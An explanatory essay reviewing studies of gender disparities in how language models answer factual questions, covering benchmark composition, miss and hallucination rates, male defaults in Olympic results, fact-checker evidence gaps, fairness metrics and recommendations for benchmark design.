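Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, pointed out that factuality tests leave out "the distribution of gender-associated facts". A fact is gender-associated if its subject or correct answer is a woman or a man, such as who won a Nobel Prize, or if it is about an event for women or for men, such as an Olympic race.

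An evaluation can ask four separate questions about such facts:

- How many of the tested facts are about women?
- Does the model make more mistakes about women or about men?
- Does it decline to answer more often about one group than the other?
- When it gives a wrong name, how often is it a woman's?

The answers can point in different directions. For example, a model that declines every question about a woman makes no mistakes about women.

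### How many questions are about women

In *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy* (2021), Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber used Wikidata, which records gender, to look up the people in four question sets. The table covers only questions that involve a person. Some involve both a woman and a man, so the rows add up to more than 100%.

| Question set | Kind of question | Women | Men |
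|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search queries | 27.6% | 76.3% |
| TriviaQA | Popular trivia | 20.3% | 83.3% |
| QB | Academic quiz questions | 9.9% | 91.6% |
| SQuAD | Questions about Wikipedia articles | 5.2% | 95.2% |

The sources behind many benchmarks also cover fewer women than men. *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* (Yunus, Chen and Demartini, 2025) puts women's share of English Wikipedia at around 17%, presumably counting only articles about people. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) reports that 28.7% of the people with a recorded gender are female. The share ranges from 0.2% of military commanders to 50% of opera singers and 81% of nurses.

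A low share of women in a benchmark isn't always a fault, since a representative sample of Nobel laureates contains few women. But it means that errors about women have little effect on the overall score, and that a separate score for women is imprecise.

The mix of subjects also makes simple comparisons misleading. On Natural Questions, the system that Gor and colleagues tested correctly answered 82% of questions about women and 71% of those about men. The person's gender had no significant effect once they accounted for profession and the form of the question. The questions about women leaned towards entertainment, which the system handled well.

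Such a mix can even hide a weakness. In this invented example, a model is three points less accurate about women in both fields:

| | Entertainment | Science | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 87% of 800 questions | 57% of 200 questions | 81% |
| Men | 90% of 400 questions | 60% of 600 questions | 72% |

Overall, the model looks nine points more accurate about women than about men, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Gor and colleagues found little evidence that accuracy was lower for women, but they warn that they had too few questions to rule this out and that the data show little about women scientists.

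Fame matters as well as profession. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared how 13 models handled facts from the most and least visited fifths of a set of Wikipedia pages. In ten of them, the main difference was that the models had stored the obscure facts but failed to recall them. A test that compares famous men with little-known women would therefore partly measure fame.

### Founders, Oscar winners and Nobel laureates

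Rhue and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name people from three lists: company founders from the Forbes Next 1000, winners of the Oscars for best actor and best actress from 1929 to 2022, and Nobel laureates from 1901 to 2022. The prompts gave the company and its industry, or the award and the year. They asked each model each question five times at each of three temperature settings (0, 0.5 and 1), which control how random the output is.

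An answer counted as correct if it contained the person's surname. Everything else was a miss, whether the model gave a wrong name or declined:

$$\text{miss rate} = \text{hallucination rate} + \text{declination rate}$$

The table gives the miss rates at temperature 0.

| List | GPT-3.5, women | GPT-3.5, men | GPT-4, women | GPT-4, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 94.0% | 95.0% | 60.9% | 65.8% |
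| Oscar winners | 37.5% | 29.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Nobel laureates | 24.1% | 35.2% | 2.0% | 4.3% |

The gap between women and men varied in direction. GPT-3.5 missed actresses more often than actors, but it missed female laureates less often than male ones. Both gaps were smaller for GPT-4, but it did better on female founders than on male ones.

Rhue and colleagues suggest that the models did better on whichever group had more web coverage. Female laureates had on average 260% more Google results than male laureates, while actresses had 17% fewer than actors. A few very famous women, such as Marie Curie, may have greatly raised the average for female laureates.

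The differences are less certain than the published statistics imply. For GPT-3.5 and the Oscars, the study gives a p-value of 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the true rates were equal. That figure matches a calculation that counts each of the five runs as a separate observation, giving about 475 per group. But at temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeating a question adds little information. Counting each of the roughly 95 winners per group once gives a p-value of about 0.2. For the laureates, the published p-value is below 0.001, but counting each of about 43 women once gives about 0.1. Neither gap would then be significant at the usual 5% level.

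The scoring rule adds another problem because it accepts any answer with the right surname. If GPT-3.5 had said that Pierre Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which went to Marie Curie alone, the rule would have marked the answer correct. Four women on the list shared a prize with a husband of the same surname: Marie Curie, Irène Joliot-Curie, Gerty Cori and May-Britt Moser. An answer that named only the husband would count as correct for the wife, and vice versa, but four people make much more difference among 43 women than among some 800 men.

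These models are also several generations old. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that three newer models recognised nearly all the public figures in its sample and gave the right gender for more than 99.9% of those they recognised. This suggests that a new test would need to use people who are less famous to find any gaps. It doesn't show that the gaps have closed, because recognising a woman and knowing her gender is easier than naming the company she founded.

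### Declining for men, guessing for women

The miss rate counts both refusals and wrong names. Rhue and colleagues separated the two for founders and found that GPT-4 refused to answer more often when the founder was a man and gave a wrong name more often when the founder was a woman. For both groups, refusals were more common than wrong names.

The table shows how this can change a comparison. The first row follows from the published miss rates, and the next two use invented numbers that fit the pattern.

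| GPT-4 on founders | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39% | 34% |
| Wrong name (invented) | 25% | 20% |
| Declined (invented) | 36% | 46% |
| Correct minus wrong | 14 | 14 |

Accuracy is five points higher for women than for men, but the share of wrong names is also five points higher, so a net score like AA-Omniscience's is the same for both.

Rhue and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that GPT-4 was less able to recognise when it lacked knowledge about women. But the prompt included only a company and an industry, not the founder's gender, so the difference must have come from the companies themselves. If women more often founded firms in industries where GPT-4 tends to guess, the same pattern would appear even if the model did not treat founders differently because of gender. Comparing women and men within each industry would help separate the two explanations.

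GPT-4 declined to answer only about prizes in 2022, after its training data ended, so the award lists provide little evidence about refusals. For that year, it declined in most runs for best actress and in only one for best actor, but this is a single pair of questions.

### Whose names appear in wrong answers

A model that doesn't know who founded a company can still make up a plausible name. In every industry, women made up a smaller share of the made-up names than of the actual founders. More than half the founders in law and policy were women, but only about 20% of the names the models returned were women's. The models often gave several names for one company, and the more names they gave, the smaller the share of women.

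With GPT-3.5, the share of women among the made-up names rose when the company's name or industry was closer in meaning to words such as "she" and "woman". With GPT-4, the link disappeared for company names and weakened for industries.

GPT-4 still seemed to replace women with men more than the reverse. When the listed founder was a woman, 33% of the names it returned were men's, but when the founder was a man, only 5% were women's. Not all of these names are wrong, because the list gives only one founder per entry, and a model that also names a woman's male co-founder may be right. Since most founders are men, this kind of mismatch happens more often when the listed founder is a woman.

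The Nobel results showed the opposite pattern. Women made up about 15% of GPT-4's wrong names but about 5% of the laureates. In physics, every woman it wrongly named was Marie Curie. A high share of women among wrong answers may therefore mean only that a model defaults to one famous woman's name.

### Two measures of fairness

Rhue and colleagues summarised their results with two numbers. The first, demographic parity difference, is a common measure in research on fair algorithms. Here it is the absolute difference between two miss rates:

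$$\text{DPD} = |\,\text{miss rate for women} - \text{miss rate for men}\,|$$

A score of zero means no difference between the two groups. For founders at temperature 0, GPT-3.5 scores 0.010 and GPT-4 scores 0.049, so GPT-3.5 looks fairer, although it missed about 95% of the founders in both groups. Because the score is an absolute value, it also doesn't show which group the model does worse on.

Their own measure, the Response Concentration Score, compares the share of each gender among the names a model gives with its share on the true list. For $K$ groups, with response shares $r_k$ and true shares $a_k$, it is

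$$\text{RCS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-|r_k-a_k|\right)^2}$$

With two groups, the shares of women and men differ from the true ones by the same amount, so the formula reduces to $1-|r-a|$, where $r$ and $a$ are the two shares of women. If women are 40% of the founders and 10% of the names, the score is 0.70.

The formula for the score doesn't include accuracy, although Rhue and colleagues write that the score also rises with it. Suppose a woman won one prize and a man another, and a model names a different man for her prize and a different woman for his. Both answers are wrong, but the score is a perfect 1. In the Oscar results, the score fell from 0.989 to 0.984 even though GPT-4 cut the miss rate from 33% to 3%.

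The values printed for the Nobel Prize can't be right. They lie between 0.030 and 0.046, while the lowest possible score is supposed to be 0.5. The formula can actually go lower on a lopsided list, but if 5% of laureates are women, even a model that named only women would score 0.05. The study also reports that 7.2% of GPT-3.5's names at temperature 0 were women's, which gives

$$1 - |0.072 - 0.05| \approx 0.98$$

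GPT-4's shares also give a score of about 0.98. The table may contain something other than the score. With the corrected values, the two models score almost the same on both award lists, so the case that GPT-4 is fairer by this measure depends on the founders, where the score rose from 0.69 to 0.92.

### Men's results by default

Olympic events allow a cleaner comparison, because many have a women's and a men's version in the same year. *Sports and Women's Sports* (Biester, 2025) used 169 such pairs of team events from the Games of 1988 to 2021. Six models answered questions such as who won the medals in the women's coxed eights in 2012, and then answered the same questions without the word "women's" or "men's".

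When the question stated the gender, Biester compared accuracy on the two versions. When it didn't, the measure depended on the reply:

- If the reply said whose results it gave, it scored 1 for men's medallists only, −1 for women's only and 0 for both.
- If it gave results without saying whose they were, Biester scored it against the men's podium and then against the women's, using F1, and subtracted the second from the first.

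In all three columns of differences below, a positive number favours men.

| Model | Accuracy (F1), gender stated | Men minus women, gender stated | Reply names the gender | Reply doesn't name it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.77 | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
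| Mistral Large | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

None of the differences in the third column is significant. With 169 events per group, the test could miss a gap of a few points, but four of the six models did slightly better on women's events, so the results don't suggest a general weakness on those events.

When no gender was stated, every model leaned towards the men's results. The lean was significant for all but the two Llama models among replies that named the gender, and for most models among replies that didn't. The last column understates how often models gave the men's results, because a country sometimes wins medals in both events. If the two podiums shared one country out of three on average, a model that always gave the men's results correctly would score 0.67. GPT-4o's 0.28 would then mean that it gave the men's results about 71% of the time.

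The default varied by sport. Averaged over all models, it was strongest in fencing (0.43), swimming (0.36) and rowing (0.28), close to zero in volleyball, field hockey and handball, and reversed in artistic gymnastics (−0.32). Biester notes that people tend to see gymnastics as a feminine sport and that American television has long covered women's gymnastics heavily. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern in the sportspeople that models generated, with more women in gymnastics and almost none in football, boxing or basketball. Basketball was nearly neutral in Biester's test, so a model that rarely names women as examples may still give women's results when asked about a tournament.

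Biester ran the test in 2024. Related evidence on newer models comes from fiction. The University of Washington (2026) described a study of 23,800 responses with animal characters from six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models left 57% of the characters without a gender, made 41% male and made 2% female. They therefore still defaulted to male when they assigned a gender, since about 95% of the characters with a gender were male. These results do not show whether the same models also default to men's results in sport.

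### Why a claim checker would accept the answer

Biester gives the 2012 coxed eights as an example. Germany, Canada and Great Britain won the men's medals, and the United States, Canada and the Netherlands won the women's. Suppose someone who has been reading about the American women's crew asks a chatbot who won the event, and it replies:

> Germany won the coxed eights at the 2012 Olympics, ahead of Canada and Great Britain.

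Suppose a model gives the men's medallists for the women's coxed eights. A claim-by-claim checker splits the answer into three claims, finds the men's results and marks all three as supported. Precision and F1@3 are both 100%. Adding context to the claims doesn't help, because "Germany won the men's coxed eights" is also true. The reader believes that Germany won the women's race, but the United States did. Only Canada's silver is right for both events.

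Claimify might discard the sentence as ambiguous, but the answer still wouldn't lose points. A list of expected facts would expose the omission only if it included both podiums.

Short-question benchmarks also miss the problem, because their designers remove or rewrite ambiguous questions so that each has one answer. GPT-5 did this for AA-Omniscience. Removing ambiguity makes grading fairer, but it also removes the questions that reveal a model's default assumptions.

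For some sports, most people who leave out the gender may mean the men's event, which would support the default, but Biester has no data on what users mean. A model that makes this assumption can still add the words "in the men's event", which lets a reader who meant the women's event ask again. GPT-4o named the gender in 86% of its replies and Llama 3.1 70B in 44%.

### Thinner evidence about women

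*Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies* (Fan and Gardent, 2022) describes a system that searches the web and writes a biography from what it finds. Fan and Gardent tested it on 1,527 women with Wikipedia articles and on a general set of biographies. For the general set, the web pages contained 39.8% of the words in the Wikipedia article, compared with 24.9% for the women.

The system's biographies of women were also less like the Wikipedia originals. Their similarity score on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, was 19.3 overall, 18.4 for women in Asia and 17.3 for women in Africa, compared with 21.8 for the general set. Fan and Gardent examined 250 sentences from Wikipedia biographies by hand and found that about half the information was missing from the web evidence.

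The comparison has weaknesses. The general set included women, and Fan and Gardent did not match the two sets by profession, country or fame. They also gathered their own web pages for the women but took those for the general set from an existing dataset. Part of the gap could come from these differences. Still, editors who write Wikipedia articles about women also say a lack of online sources is a major obstacle. The physicist Donna Strickland had no Wikipedia article when she won a Nobel Prize in 2018, because there was too little about her on the web to support one.

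If a checker treats missing evidence as a failed claim, thinner evidence could make a model look less accurate about women than it is. Suppose 90% of a model's claims are true for both women and men, and the checker wrongly accepts 20% of false claims for both. It accepts 85% of true claims about men but, because it finds less evidence, only 75% of those about women. The measured precision is then

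$$\text{men: } 0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 78.5\%$$

$$\text{women: } 0.90 \times 0.75 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 69.5\%$$

The checker reports a gap of nine points where none exists.

Evidence about women is not always thinner than evidence about men. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, cites a finding that entries for women and men are of similar quality. *SQuIREL* (2026) compared entries for writers and found that nationality mattered more than gender. Among British writers, 24% of men and 15% of women had rich entries, compared with 1% of both men and women among Nigerian writers. Among the Nigerians, 80% of men and 66% of women had only minimal entries. A benchmark that dropped people with minimal entries would therefore lose most Nigerian writers, and a larger share of the men than of the women.

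### Verdicts that change with the speaker

Testing whether checkers reject more true claims about women requires claims about comparable women and men that are already known to be true or false. *Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) reports a similar test, but it varied the gender of the person making the claim instead of the person the claim was about.

One test used 8,243 statements that the fact-checking website PolitiFact had rated and gave each speaker's job title in three versions, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman". Six models each judged every version true or false five times, from memory. The verdict changed between the male and female versions for 6.5% to 23.6% of statements, depending on the model.

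Some of these changes are probably random, because a model's answers can vary even when the title stays the same. Random changes should cancel out, so the net shift is a better sign of bias, and it was small. Gemma 3 and two Llama models called statements false about two percentage points more often when the speaker was a man. Phi-4 and Qwen 3 did so more often when the speaker was a woman, but by less than one point. GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant shift.

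The strongest effects therefore worked against men. But the models had no evidence to read, so the study doesn't show what happens when a search returns fewer pages about a woman. Chalehchaleh and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sobhani and Delany, in which older fake-news classifiers did better on texts associated with men. Those classifiers had learned from datasets with more such texts, so they may not behave like a language model that checks claims against search results.

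### Factual gender and stereotypes

Not every difference in how a model treats women and men is a fault. The winner of the Oscar for best actress is a woman, so GPT-3.5 made a factual error when it said that Fredric March won the 1932 award. A model that assumes a nurse is a woman makes a different kind of mistake, because the word "nurse" doesn't specify gender. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, call the first kind of knowledge factual gender and the second stereotypical gender. A model should complete "The sister is nice, isn't" with "she", but it has no factual reason to do the same for "The nurse is nice, isn't".

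An earlier benchmark combines both requirements in one score. Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DIFAIR*, collected 984 sentences in which the context determines the gender of a missing word and 1,522 in which it doesn't. Let $p_m$ and $p_f$ be the probabilities that a model gives to its most likely male and female words. The two parts of the score are

$$\text{GSS} = \text{average of } |p_m - p_f| \text{ where the gender is clear}$$

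$$\text{GNS} = 1 - \text{average of } |p_m - p_f| \text{ where it is open}$$

The final score, gender invariance, is the harmonic mean of the two. A person scored 93.9% and the best model 70.0%. Small "distilled" copies of two models looked less biased than the originals on the open sentences but were worse at using clear gender cues, so they would have appeared to be an improvement on a test of bias alone. The formula also doesn't account for which gender is correct, since $|p_m - p_f|$ is just as large when a model assigns the high probability to the wrong one.

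Veloso and Schütze found a similar trade-off inside two models. They switched off the 50 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that contributed most to stereotyped predictions. The average probability of the stereotyped word fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, which would improve the model's score on a bias benchmark. But the probability of the right word in factual sentences also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. Both studies used small or old models, and developers of current chatbots may use other methods to reduce bias. A developer who makes a model more neutral should still test whether it has lost facts.

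A factuality benchmark should judge answers by whether they are true, not by whether they name equal numbers of women and men. If a model named women as the winners of half the physics prizes, most of those answers would be wrong. It is still reasonable to choose equal numbers of questions about women and men, because this makes the two scores equally precise.

### What a benchmark would have to report

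A benchmark should first report how many questions concern women, men, both or neither, and how its designers classified them. Gor and colleagues relied on Wikidata for gender, while Rhue and colleagues inferred founders' gender from their first names, a method that can misclassify people. Most of these studies compare only women and men. Under Wikidata's current labels, nonbinary and trans people make up 0.02% of those with a recorded gender, so a random sample would include too few to score separately.

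The questions about women and men should also match in field, period, wording and the person's fame. The acting Oscars and the Olympics provide ready-made pairs because they have separate categories for women and men, but most fields don't. For founders, a benchmark designer could pair a woman and a man from the same industry whose companies have had similar coverage.

Pairs also make small gaps easier to detect. Suppose a model answers 1,000 pairs of questions with these results:

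| | Right about the man | Wrong about the man |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the woman | 700 | 60 |
| Wrong about the woman | 90 | 150 |

Accuracy is 79% for men and 76% for women. If these were two unrelated sets of 1,000 questions, the gap of three points would not be significant ($p \approx 0.11$). With pairs, only the 150 in which the model got one answer right and the other wrong matter. If there were no real difference, they should split about evenly. The test statistic is

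$$z = \frac{90-60}{\sqrt{90+60}} \approx 2.4$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.014. Asking each question several times can show how stable the answers are, but each pair should count only once in this test.

For each group, the benchmark should report the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers separately, because a single score can hide a difference in one of them. It should also break down wrong answers by the gender of the person named and count the different names, so that readers don't mistake repeated answers of "Marie Curie" for broad knowledge of women in physics. It should put ambiguous questions in a separate set and record whether the model gave the women's result, the men's result or both, and whether the answer specified which.

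For long answers, people would also have to label a sample of claims about women and another about men, and report how often the checker rejects true claims in each. Without those two rates, a lower precision score for women could mean that the model makes up more about them, or only that the checker found less source text about them.
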